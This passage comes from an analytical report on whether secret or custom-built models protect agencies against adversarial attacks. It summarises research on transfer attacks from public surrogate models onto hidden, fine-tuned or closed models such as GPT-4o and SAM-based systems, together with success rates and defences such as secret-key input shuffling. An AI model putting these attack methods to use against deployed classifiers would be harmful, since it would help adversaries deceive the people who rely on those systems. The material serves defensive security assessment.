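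The experiment doesn't show that an agency can rely on an undisclosed architecture. It included only three designs, so an adversary who built one surrogate of each would always have had a match. The models were also fine-tuned. If two models of the same design started from the same published parameters, part of the apparent effect of architecture came from that shared starting point.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a more recent experiment by three researchers at the defence company Thales, found a much smaller effect. The researchers trained five published detectors on the same collection of real and forged faces, and limited the attacks to changing each colour value by at most 9 steps out of 255. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time against the detector used to prepare it and 89.8 per cent of the time against detectors of a different design. The success rates of two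 weaker attacks fell further, from 71.7 to 56.5 per cent and from 85.8 to 59.9 per cent. Against the strongest attack, hiding the design would have helped the agency catch about one more forgery in ten.

Using a different architecture from the attacker's can make a defender's model more vulnerable. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) prepared attack inputs on a neural network that reads handwritten digits and tried them on two groups of 100 target models. The inputs worked 8 per cent of the time on average against networks with the same design and training data. They worked 74 per cent of the time against random forests, which classify inputs using many small decision trees.

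Demontis and colleagues had found the same weakness and examined the trees to find the cause. One tree classified a digit as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a nine otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, too little for a person to notice. An unfamiliar design can differ from the surrogate in every respect and still be easy to fool, because it is sensitive to almost any change. But when Demontis and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add only a few features to each app, random forests were much more robust than they had been on the digits. An agency can't tell whether an unusual architecture is safer without attacking it as its adversary would.

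An adversary has no simple rule for choosing a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues recommend simple surrogates because their gradients vary less from one training set to another. Alecci and colleagues disagreed because they found no architecture that was clearly the best surrogate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Alecci and colleagues compared different architectures by their number of parameters. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models of the same kind, such as two neural networks with weaker and stronger limits on overfitting.

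A model's accuracy also seems to affect how well attacks transfer to it. Attacks transferred poorly when the task was telling bicycles from motorbikes, which the models did almost perfectly. They transferred very well when the task was telling men from women, where some models scored only slightly above 0.8 (1 is perfect). Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but an agency that gives up a large public training set to have a private model may end up with a less accurate one. It could then lose more robustness through lower accuracy than it gains from the model being hard to copy.

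An adversary whose surrogate is bad enough can use simple edits instead. Alecci and colleagues compared each simple edit with each of the seven attacks in all eight cases, for a total of 336 comparisons per task. The simple edit did better 79 times for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 times for cats and dogs, and 101 times for men and women, mostly in cases where the architectures differed. Simple edits were not very effective overall, and the most effective one, the black square, also did the most visible damage. But they need no preparation or knowledge of the target, so secrecy can't make them harder.

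### Adding adversarial training to secrecy

An agency might combine a secret model with adversarial training, hoping to benefit from both. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiment with nine kinds of adversarial training, bringing the total to nearly 130,000 tests. It measured how much each kind reduced an attack's success rate compared with an ordinary model. The largest reduction was almost 97 per cent, on bicycles and motorbikes.

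The reductions were largest when the surrogate and target models had the same architecture, where attacks had also been most dangerous. So secrecy and adversarial training mostly stop the same attacks, and an agency gains less from adversarial training if attackers are already unfamiliar with its model.

In 20.53 per cent of the tests, adversarial training made the model easier to fool. Marchiori and colleagues report that 81 per cent of these failures occurred in the four cases where the two models had different architectures, but those cases also contain two-thirds of all the tests. Adjusting for that, the failure rate was about a quarter with different architectures and about one in nine with the same architecture. By the same calculation, the rate was nearly the same whether or not the two models had been trained on images from the same source. Most of the failures are less alarming than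 they sound, because nearly three-quarters involved attacks that originally succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

The benefits may also be overstated. Marchiori and colleagues prepared all their attacks on surrogates without adversarial training, but in the disclosure game, an attacker did much better against a hardened target after hardening its own surrogate.

### Training data

Data can be private to different degrees. An agency may have pictures that the adversary lacks, but from the same collection the adversary's pictures came from. It may have a separate collection of the same kind of pictures. Or it may have material from sensors that the adversary doesn't own and can't rent. Laboratory evidence is strongest for the first case, where the data is least private.

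In the test on handwritten digits, the surrogate and target models were trained on separate sets of pictures, and attacks still transferred. Demontis and colleagues then cut the surrogates' training set to a fifth of its size, or 1,180 pictures. Attacks prepared on the simpler surrogates still caused about as many errors as before. The researchers concluded that an attacker with almost no knowledge of a classifier can often fool it after collecting a small amount of similar data. The size of a ten-million-image archive is therefore not an obstacle in itself if an attacker can buy a few thousand similar images.

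Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of shared data directly in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They observed that companies often publish the types of model they use but rarely share their labelled data, so an outsider will usually know more about the architecture than about the training set. They therefore gave the surrogate and target models the same architecture and varied the number of training pictures the two shared, from none to all. They trained every model on half of the available pictures to keep the training sets the same size.

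The imagined adversary resembles one facing a closed network. It gets no answers from the target and has only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender. The attack must also reach some minimum success rate to be worth launching.

Richards and colleagues found that a lack of common data could reduce success considerably, but that success did not rise steadily with the share of common pictures, and that the pattern differed between image collections. An adversary that learned it held half of the agency's pictures still couldn't work out its chances. This uncertainty is a disadvantage when there is only one attempt, and average success rates don't reflect it.

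Both experiments divided up a single public collection, so the surrogate's and the target's pictures were of exactly the same kind. Alecci and colleagues instead collected pictures from two search engines, Bing and Google. They report that the source of the pictures affected transfer, but their main analysis compares attacks from Bing surrogates on Google targets with attacks in the other direction. The surrogate's source differs from the target's in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how much this mismatch hurts the adversary. The results in the two directions were nearly the same for cats and dogs, but for men and women, attacks on the Google models worked better, perhaps because those models were less accurate. Bing and Google also index much of the same web, and their pictures differ from each other far less than a search engine's pictures differ from a spy satellite's.

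The Thales experiment seems at first to fill this gap, since two of its four cases are called "cross-dataset". The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Surrogate and images | PGD (strongest attack) | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, familiar images | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| Different detector, familiar images | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Same detector, new images | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
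| Different detector, new images | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

The researchers trained every surrogate and every target on the same collection, FaceForensics++, so no detector had private training data in any of the four cases. They changed only the images on which they tested the attacks, taking the new ones from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. The drop from 89.8 to 66.7 per cent therefore does not measure the value of private training data.

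The 65.1 per cent figure is especially clear evidence of this. Judging by the study's formulas, the attacker in that case prepared each input on the same detector it was trying to fool. It had all the parameters and knew everything about the training, so ignorance of the target can't explain why its success rate was 34.5 percentage points lower than on the familiar images. Once the images were new, using a different detector as the surrogate did not reduce success any further.

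The detectors were also much worse at judging the new images before any attack. Their average AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image, was 95.4 per cent on the familiar images and 79.8 per cent on the new ones. The study counts an attack as successful if the detector misclassifies the altered image, so some successes on the new images may be errors the detector would have made anyway. A clean test would train surrogates and targets on different collections and attack the same images with both.

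The results on the second collection show a different problem for the defender, which is that adversarial training may not protect a detector against unfamiliar images. On familiar images, training with examples from several surrogates cut the average success rate of attacks transferred from different detectors from 68.7 to 14.4 per cent. On the new images, the rate fell only from 55.8 to 54.1 per cent, and one other kind of adversarial training raised it to 66.0. An adversary can choose to send a kind of forgery that the agency's training data doesn't include. Private data can therefore hurt the agency by leaving its model unprepared for material from elsewhere, even though it can also help by making the model unpredictable.

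### Class balance and hidden labels

The things that agencies look for are usually rare. A satellite archive has far more lorries than missile launchers, so training data drawn from it will contain few examples of the launchers. Alecci and colleagues found that this imbalance makes it easier to disguise the rare class as the common one than the reverse. They tested models that told men from women, with a ratio of 20 to 80 in the target's training set. Their best attack could always make members of the rare class pass as the common one, whatever balance the surrogate had, but disguising the common class as the rare one was extremely difficult. The rare class also needed only a slight alteration, while the common class needed a large one.

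In imagery, a launcher would pass as a lorry more easily than the reverse. That would help an adversary who wants to hide something and hinder one who wants to plant decoys. The agency can make hiding harder by training on a more even mixture, which doesn't require secrecy. Keeping the ratio secret has some value, since Alecci and colleagues found that a difference in balance between surrogate and target could severely weaken an attack. But the ratio is one number, so an adversary can cover the likely values with a few surrogates.

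The agency can also keep its list of labels secret. An outsider may not know whether a model separates vehicles into three types or forty, or whether it has a category for decoys. Richards and colleagues give a civilian example, a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Patients seeking drugs would like to fool the model, but they can't query it, and they wouldn't know which categories it uses because medicine has so many ways of classifying pain.

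To test the effect of keeping labels secret, Richards and colleagues gave each model half of the labels in an image collection and varied how many the surrogate and the target had in common. As with shared pictures, success did not rise with the overlap in the expected way. When both sides used adversarial training, it sometimes helped the attacker. The researchers then designed an attack that doesn't depend on any particular label being in the target's list, which let the attacker reliably estimate the lowest success rate to expect. A secret list of labels can therefore make an attack harder to plan, but an adversary who knows about this method can recover much of its confidence.

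### Causing an error and choosing the error

If a detector has only two labels, it can misclassify a forged video only as authentic, which is all the forger needs. When a model has many labels, the adversary may care which wrong one it assigns. Almost any other label will keep a launcher out of a report, although "unidentified military vehicle" might attract attention. But an adversary who wants an analyst to believe in a tank battalion that doesn't exist needs the model to output "tank".

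An attack is untargeted if any error counts as success and targeted if only a particular error does. Targeted attacks transfer less well. Katzir and Elovici measured transfer for both kinds by training 100 target models that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. On handwritten digits, 8 per cent of inputs caused some error in the target, and 2 per cent caused the same error as in the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 36 and 23 per cent.

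When the adversary needed a particular error, its successes fell by three-quarters on one collection and by about a third on the other. The second result is less comforting for a defender, because it shows that targets that were fooled usually made the same error as the surrogate. They repeated the surrogate's error in 23 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 4 per cent expected if their errors had been spread randomly over the nine wrong answers.

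All four rates probably understate what a serious adversary could achieve. Katzir and Elovici used an attack that stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and such inputs transfer poorly. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks work better if they push an input far beyond the boundary, so that the surrogate misclassifies it with high confidence. Earlier experiments cited by Katzir and Elovici had success rates of roughly 30 to 70 per cent.

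But Katzir and Elovici focus on whether an adversary can know in advance that a particular input will work, rather than on the averages. Their examples are state espionage, where operations take months or years to prepare, and a traveller who alters his appearance to get past an airport's face-recognition system. They argue that the traveller would not accept an 80 per cent chance of success, because a 20 per cent chance of arrest is too high. They conclude that the threat from transfer attacks is much lower than people think, and that defenders can probably disregard it where the attacker is sensitive to failure.

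Their evidence is that very similar surrogates gave different forecasts. They prepared matching inputs on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, and compared how the inputs performed against 100 targets. After they excluded inputs that fooled no target, the two sets of inputs had the same outcome, success or failure, in 27 per cent of untargeted attacks and 14 per cent of targeted ones.

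This is a good argument against relying on one surrogate, but it is weaker against an adversary with many. The 100 targets were all trained in the same way, so the adversary could train 100 such models and look for an input that fools most of them. An input that fools 80 of the 100 should have about an 80 per cent chance of fooling the next model of the same type. Katzir and Elovici found that such inputs are rare, but an adversary planning one forgery needs only one. Their traveller wants certainty, which this doesn't give, but intelligence services have often acted on worse odds.

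The forecast fails if the target is a different type of model. When Katzir and Elovici compared how well each input did against neural networks with how well it did against random forests, the correlation was only 0.24. Success against a hundred networks was therefore a poor predictor of success against a forest, even though the forests were easier to fool on average. This may be the best argument for a custom model from laboratory tests. Even if such a model is no harder to deceive, the adversary can no longer use rehearsals to choose which forgery to send, and it has no way of finding out before the operation which one will work.

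### Stronger adversaries and real material

Most of these experiments prepare each input on one surrogate and average the results over all the surrogates. According to the simplified model, this exaggerates the value of a private model most when the model has least in common with the surrogates. Going from one surrogate to ten raises the cosine only from 0.90 to 0.94 if the target shares 90 per cent of its gradient with the surrogates, but from 0.10 to 0.23 if it shares 10 per cent. A state service that trains dozens of surrogates would therefore improve its attacks most in the cases where secrecy appears most effective in these experiments.

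The data are a bigger limitation. The models learned from handwritten digits, everyday photographs, faces and Android apps, in collections of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples. None of the six studies used satellite pictures, radar or intercepted text. A radar image depends on the wavelength and viewing angle as well as the object, so a surrogate trained on one company's radar could have a very different gradient from a model trained on a military satellite's. Large archives might instead push all models towards the same reliable cues and make them more alike, and these experiments don't show which is more likely.

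The attackers could also usually change any pixel. Alecci and colleagues explain that the FAIL scheme, proposed by Suciu and colleagues, covers which features an adversary knows about and how the adversary can modify them, separately from knowledge of the architecture and the data. Someone hiding a vehicle from a satellite can't edit the image file, but they can paint the vehicle, cover it or park it under a tree. The disguise has to work in weather and light they don't control, so the laboratory success rates are probably higher than attackers would achieve with physical objects.

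The measured success rates may be too low for files that the adversary supplies. The Thales researchers allowed only faint changes. The more permissive Alecci and colleagues required an average structural similarity of at least 0.4, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Nobody enforces such limits when a model screens a million files and passes on a thousand. An adversary who wants its file to stay rejected can double or triple the size of the alteration, which is enough to offset a cosine of a half or a third under the formula for the loss.

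## Laboratory tests of models adapted from public or commercial ones

An agency that can't pay for a model built from scratch can secretly adapt a commercial or open-weight one. The adversary can still obtain the base model, so only the agency's changes are secret. In many tests, attackers who had the base model did well without knowing how it had been adapted.

### What fine-tuning changes

An image model usually consists of an encoder, also called a backbone, that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller output layer that turns the features into labels. The developer trains the encoder on a huge collection of pictures, which teaches it to respond to edges, textures, shapes and whole objects. An agency that wants to sort aerial photographs can reuse the encoder and teach the model only the agency's own labels.

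The cheapest method is to freeze the encoder and train a new output layer. A light adapter also leaves the encoder's weights fixed but adds small trainable parts to it. The best-known adapter, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices that the agency trains. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. If B and A are only eight numbers wide, they contain 12,288 between them, about 2 per cent as many. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, but it starts from the public values and usually takes small steps, to avoid destroying what the encoder has already learned.

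An adversary who has the public encoder can alter a picture until its features no longer resemble those of the original. If the agency kept the encoder frozen when adapting the model, the model's output layer receives the same distorted features, and the adversary doesn't need to know the labels or have any of the agency's pictures. Adapters and full fine-tuning change the features, so they should make the attack somewhat less effective. Under the gradient account of transfer, an adapted model's gradient should be more similar to that of its base model than to that of an unrelated model.

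Early experiments supported this explanation. *Renofeation* (2020) found that attacks prepared on a base model worked less well the further fine-tuning had moved a model from that base. Models that were retrained instead of fine-tuned resisted the attack. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that full fine-tuning left models more robust than partial fine-tuning did. On two tasks where models trained from scratch already did well, starting from a public base added little accuracy and made the models much easier to fool. An agency with plenty of labelled pictures may therefore lose little accuracy by training from scratch.

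### Attacks from a known base on a hidden descendant

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested an attack on 14 public encoders with new output layers. The attack succeeded without access to the encoder's original training data or the data for the new task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) asked which facts about the adaptation would help an attacker most. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, using two general collections of small photographs and two specialised ones, of pets and flowers. They added one or three output layers and retrained either the whole model or only those layers. They then compared surrogates and targets built on the same encoder, in about 20,000 tests.

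Attackers lost most by not knowing whether the defender had retrained the whole model. Not knowing the training data mattered less, and not knowing the number of new layers mattered least. Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that used only the public encoder. It generally did better than attacks built on surrogates that the attacker had adapted with partial knowledge of the target. In a test with one encoder, it did about as well as attacks built on surrogates that matched the target in everything but batch size and weights. An adversary who knows the base model may therefore gain little by imitating the agency's fine-tuning, and so may not need to collect similar pictures.

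Arakelyan and colleagues report that their encoder attack also beat a strong query-based attack. That result is less impressive because they allowed the query-based attack only ten queries per picture, and they note elsewhere that such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. The encoder attack shifted the target's output probabilities more than a white-box attack did. This could help a defender, because they suggest that shifts in a model's uncertainty make altered inputs easier to detect.

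### How much of the model the agency retrains

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compared the methods of fine-tuning directly. They prepared inputs on three public encoders and tried them on classifiers that used the same encoders. The table shows the percentage of altered pictures that the classifiers still labelled correctly:

| Encoder | New output layer only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
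|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA barely helped, but full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks. Based on these figures, full fine-tuning would be an attractive alternative to a custom model, since it needs far less data and computing than training an encoder.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, adapted three encoders to ten image datasets, including ones of cars, birds and aircraft. Their attack, by contrast, caused errors on 93.1 per cent of images after full fine-tuning, 95.2 per cent after LoRA and 95.3 per cent after another lightweight adapter. For distinguishing types of aircraft, the rate after full fine-tuning was 98 or 99 per cent for every encoder.

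The size of the alteration might explain the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues let every colour value change by up to 10 steps out of 255, while Pulfer and colleagues set a limit of 8 and generally kept the typical change to about 2.6. The fine-tuning data also differed. Pulfer and colleagues retrained their models on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and this may have moved the weights further from their public values than Zheng and colleagues' smaller collections did. The choice of encoder can't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested MAE.

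The results also depend on the attack. Against the same fully fine-tuned models, an older attack averaged only 50.7 per cent, with 94.7 per cent on descendants of one encoder and 23.0 per cent on descendants of another. An agency that tested its model with the older attack could easily have concluded that full fine-tuning was enough protection. Full fine-tuning was safer than LoRA on average in both experiments, by about two percentage points in one and more than 70 in the other.

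Zheng and colleagues counted every error, including those the models would have made without an attack, and the meaning of their success rates depends on the number of labels. An attack that scrambles the features makes the model's output close to random, and a random choice among ten labels is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Most of their success rates on ten-label collections of everyday objects were close to 90 per cent. A deepfake detector has two labels, so random output would let through about half of the forgeries, and a detector that treats strange features as a sign of forgery might let through none.

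Scrambling a model's features does little to help an adversary who needs it to output a particular label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes earlier attacks on hidden adapted models as untargeted and proposes a targeted one.

An agency can also keep a public base model and harden it against attack. When Zheng and colleagues used an encoder that its developers had adversarially trained, their attack's success rate fell well below 30 per cent after full fine-tuning and below 45 per cent after LoRA. They also fine-tuned an ordinary encoder on examples of their own attack. The resulting classifier labelled 87.8 per cent of altered pictures correctly, up from 8.1 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 90.5 per cent, about seven points below that of a model hardened against the older attack.

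The test of the hardened public encoder is stronger evidence because the attacker also had the hardened encoder. In the other test the attacker used the ordinary encoder, and the disclosure game suggests that an adversary who first hardened its own copy would do better. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence meant to avoid the loss of accuracy and protect many models adapted from the same encoder at once.

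### Aerial photographs, camouflage and medical scans

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) classified aerial photographs, which are closer to an intelligence agency's material than pictures of cars and birds are. Their two collections include airports, harbours, storage tanks and railway stations. They took four networks that others had trained on ImageNet, froze most of the weights and retrained only the last layer or the last three. This is common practice in remote sensing, where labelled pictures are scarce.

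The attacker had the ImageNet network and 5,000 everyday photographs, but no aerial photographs and no information about the new labels. It used these to make patterns that it could add to any aerial photograph, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. Accuracy fell from 87–94 per cent to 5–28 per cent. An adversary who knew the base model could therefore prepare such an attack without any aerial photographs.

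The attack lost about half of its effect when the surrogate and the target used different architectures. On the smaller collection, accuracy fell by about 75 percentage points when the base matched, and by an average of about 39 points across the 20 pairs with different architectures. Among these pairs, the most effective attack cut accuracy from 93.2 to 33.4 per cent, and the least effective cut it from 93.8 to 72.8 per cent. Most of the target networks had also been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection a base trained on other pictures would give.

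*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studied models that compare two overhead pictures of the same place to find what has changed. Attacks built on one architecture worked much less well against another than white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the target model. The paper warns against treating this difference as security, because the attacker did not try better surrogate models, attacks designed to transfer, or queries to the target.

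Camouflage is even closer to what an adversary would want to test. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), an open Meta model that outlines objects in pictures. Other researchers had adapted SAM with lightweight adapters and new output stages to find camouflaged objects, shadows, and organs in medical scans. The attacker had SAM but none of the data used to adapt it.

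On the medical scans, the new attack cut a score for how well the model's outlines overlapped the correct ones from 81.9 out of 100 to 5.2, while older attacks cut it to between 25.7 and 43.2. On the largest camouflage collection, the new attack cut a score for structural similarity to the correct outline from 0.88 to 0.36, but an older attack did almost as well. The new attack therefore helped most with scans, which look least like the photographs that SAM learned from. The unusual images gave the adapted model some protection against older attacks, but the new attack removed most of it.

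*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) calls SAM's weaknesses a single-point risk, since one flaw can affect many applications built on it. If several agencies separately adapted the same base model, one flaw could likewise cause all their models to fail, even if the agencies shared no data.

### From open encoders to closed commercial models

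An agency may instead adapt a closed model, whose weights the vendor does not release. The adversary then has to prepare its inputs on open encoders. Many researchers use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. Others have trained encoders of the same type, and many open models that answer questions about pictures combine such an encoder with a language model.

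Attacks carry over between encoders of this type. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested its method on nine CLIP encoders, in classification and image search, and reports that the method beat earlier ones on all nine. But success rates can fall a lot from one encoder to another. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of AI agents that are supposed to respect a price limit, reports a success rate of 82 per cent on its reference CLIP encoder, 52 per cent on another CLIP-type encoder, and 45 and 39 per cent on two less closely related encoders.

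The same study tested attacks on GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, using inputs prepared on other models, called surrogates. Inputs prepared on one of two open models succeeded 13 or 16 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Inputs prepared on both succeeded 41 per cent of the time, and adding two more surrogates raised this only to 45 per cent. The study describes these figures as rounded and descriptive, but they suggest that testing with a single surrogate could underestimate the success rate of attacks on a closed model by a factor of about three.

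Other results for closed models vary widely. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title a success rate above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It also reports that an earlier attack succeeded only 22 per cent of the time against Google's Bard, and that another had limited success against commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective against closed models than against open ones. It therefore used inputs prepared on three CLIP encoders at once, and reports that this version outperformed earlier attacks against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

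These rates are hard to compare, partly because a chatbot produces a description and researchers must decide how wrong it has to be for an attack to count as a success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) partly avoids this problem by counting how often its attack did more damage than a rival attack on the same picture. The paper's attack did more damage in 67 per cent of comparisons on Claude-3.5, 62 per cent on GPT-4o and 57 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. These figures don't measure how often either attack fooled the model.

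The service that runs a model may add protection. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tested its inputs on an online SAM service and found it more resistant than the laboratory models. The researchers could not tell why, but suspected countermeasures or the way the service processes uploaded pictures. Pulfer and colleagues say that resizing or flipping a picture weakens their attack.

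An adversary can usually buy access to the same commercial model an agency uses and test attacks on it, so a low rate of transfer for attacks developed on open encoders would not show that the agency is safe.

### Whether separately built models make the same mistakes

A model that an agency builds from scratch could still make the same mistakes as public models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

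When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where questions usually have nine wrong options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more, but the effect was small. On Helm it was worth 2.2 percentage points once Kim and colleagues had allowed for accuracy, and accuracy mattered much more. Their regression predicts the following agreement between models from different companies:

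- 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average
- 60 per cent if both are of average accuracy
- 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average

An agency that changed supplier to avoid shared mistakes would therefore gain little on these questions. If it insisted on the most accurate model, it would tend to get one that makes similar mistakes to the other top models. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

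Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Models that have read similar material tend to pick the same plausible wrong option, and if the official answer is mistaken, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one. That would make accurate models in particular seem to share errors. The measure also includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows whether they make the same mistakes, not how often one model will miss a question that the other missed.

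Nobody had altered these questions to deceive a model, so the results provide little evidence about faint patterns in pictures. They are more relevant to ordinary deception, such as a misleading document that an adversary has tested on public models. If the agency's model tends to choose the same wrong answers as those models, the adversary may also get the particular misreading it wants.

Two of the models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An agency therefore can't assume that products from two vendors are different models, and it should compare their errors before paying extra for a supposedly independent one.

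### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that separately built models become more alike internally as they grow and improve, because they all approximate the structure of the same world. This would apply even to models with different architectures, or to one trained on pictures and another on text. If the hypothesis is right, a very good custom model would come to resemble the public ones whatever its owner did to keep it different.

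Researchers test how similar two models are by comparing how they arrange the same items. One method uses each model to find, for every photograph in a set of 1,000, the ten others with the most similar features. Two unrelated models' lists would overlap by about 1 per cent by chance, so a much larger overlap is evidence that the models are similar. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the photographs.

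Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a larger model can get a higher similarity score just because it is larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the score that chance alone would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests from this result that some of the original evidence may reflect chance correlations.

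The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove signs of convergence when applied to the best score among many pairs of layers, so models may be converging as a whole after all.

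The finding that has held up best is that models agree about which pictures are neighbours. If two models both place a good inflatable tank among real tanks, a decoy that works on one may well work on the other. A faint pattern exploits how a model's features respond to changes that hardly ever occur in real pictures, and two models that agree about every real picture can still respond differently to those changes. A custom model may therefore protect better against finely tuned patterns than against convincing decoys.

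### How different a custom model would be

Pulfer and colleagues' comparison of 18 public encoders suggests that an agency can block many simple attacks by training its own encoder, even on the same public pictures everyone else uses. The DINOv2 models had learned from a collection that included ImageNet, and all the others had learned from ImageNet itself. Attacks prepared on one encoder only occasionally affected others, and then only moderately. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes in the same family, but it was still inconsistent.

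A custom model trained on public data would probably do less well against an adversary who uses several surrogates or an attack designed to transfer. In the tests on CLIP encoders and GPT-4o, such attackers recovered part of the success they lost when the encoder changed. The custom model would be harder to attack than an adapted model, which an adversary can attack through its base, but easier than a model whose data no outsider can approximate.

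An agency could get part of the same benefit by hiding which base model it adapted. An adversary could prepare for several likely bases, but one who guessed wrong would lose much more than one who knew the base but lacked the fine-tuning data. A vendor's documentation could reveal the base, but keeping it secret takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to protect it at least as carefully as the fine-tuning data.

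Arakelyan, Zheng, Pulfer, Bai and their colleagues varied the encoder, the task or the method of fine-tuning, but none of them mixed private pictures into an encoder's training in measured proportions. An agency therefore can't tell from their results whether a custom model would need as little as 5 per cent private data or more than 90 per cent. Shared pictures had an uneven effect in Richards and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that there may be no simple threshold.

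The kind of private data may matter more than the amount. Zheng and colleagues' attack was least successful on house numbers, which look little like the photographs in ImageNet. On models adapted from one encoder, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning, 78 per cent after LoRA and 90 per cent after the other adapter. Unusual data apparently protected those models only when training could change the whole encoder. This evidence is only suggestive, because on models adapted from the other two encoders the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time even after full fine-tuning.

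Before commissioning a large model, an agency could measure the effect on its own material. It could train several small encoders with different shares of private pictures, have a team without access to those pictures attack them using public surrogate models, and find the share at which the attacks' success rate starts to fall. The results may not hold for a large model, but the test would cost much less than a full custom model that turned out to make the same mistakes as public ones.

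## Laboratory tests of secret keys, model rotation and several models at once

An agency that cannot pay for a custom model can try to make an ordinary one less predictable by scrambling every input with a secret key, switching between models, or comparing the answers of several. The case for a custom model would be weaker if any of these methods protected as well as a model trained from scratch. Researchers have mostly tested them on small images and malicious apps, and have often tested defences they invented themselves.

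### Secret keys

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) aimed to build a defence that satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. A secret key sets a random order for an image's pixels. The defender trains a classifier on images shuffled into that order, and shuffles every new image the same way before classifying it. The attacker may know the method, the architecture and the training data, and may see the label the classifier gives any image, but has neither the key nor the shuffled images.

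On handwritten digits, attacks that raised an ordinary classifier's error rate to between 92 and 100 per cent raised the keyed classifier's to between 9 and 18 per cent. The key increased the error rate on unaltered digits from 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 3 per cent. On pictures of clothes, the strongest attack raised the keyed classifier's error rate only slightly, from 11.5 per cent to between 12 and 13.5 per cent. A cruder attack still caused 27.5 per cent errors despite the shuffling.

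These pictures have 784 pixels, which can be shuffled in 784! ways, a number with more than 1,900 digits. No adversary could try them all, but one who knows the method can train surrogate models with its own keys. Taran and colleagues appear to have prepared their attacks using ordinary classifiers without keys, which is an easier test for the defence.

The key is also harder to replace than a cryptographic key. The classifier works only with the key it was trained on, so an agency that loses the key has to train the model again.

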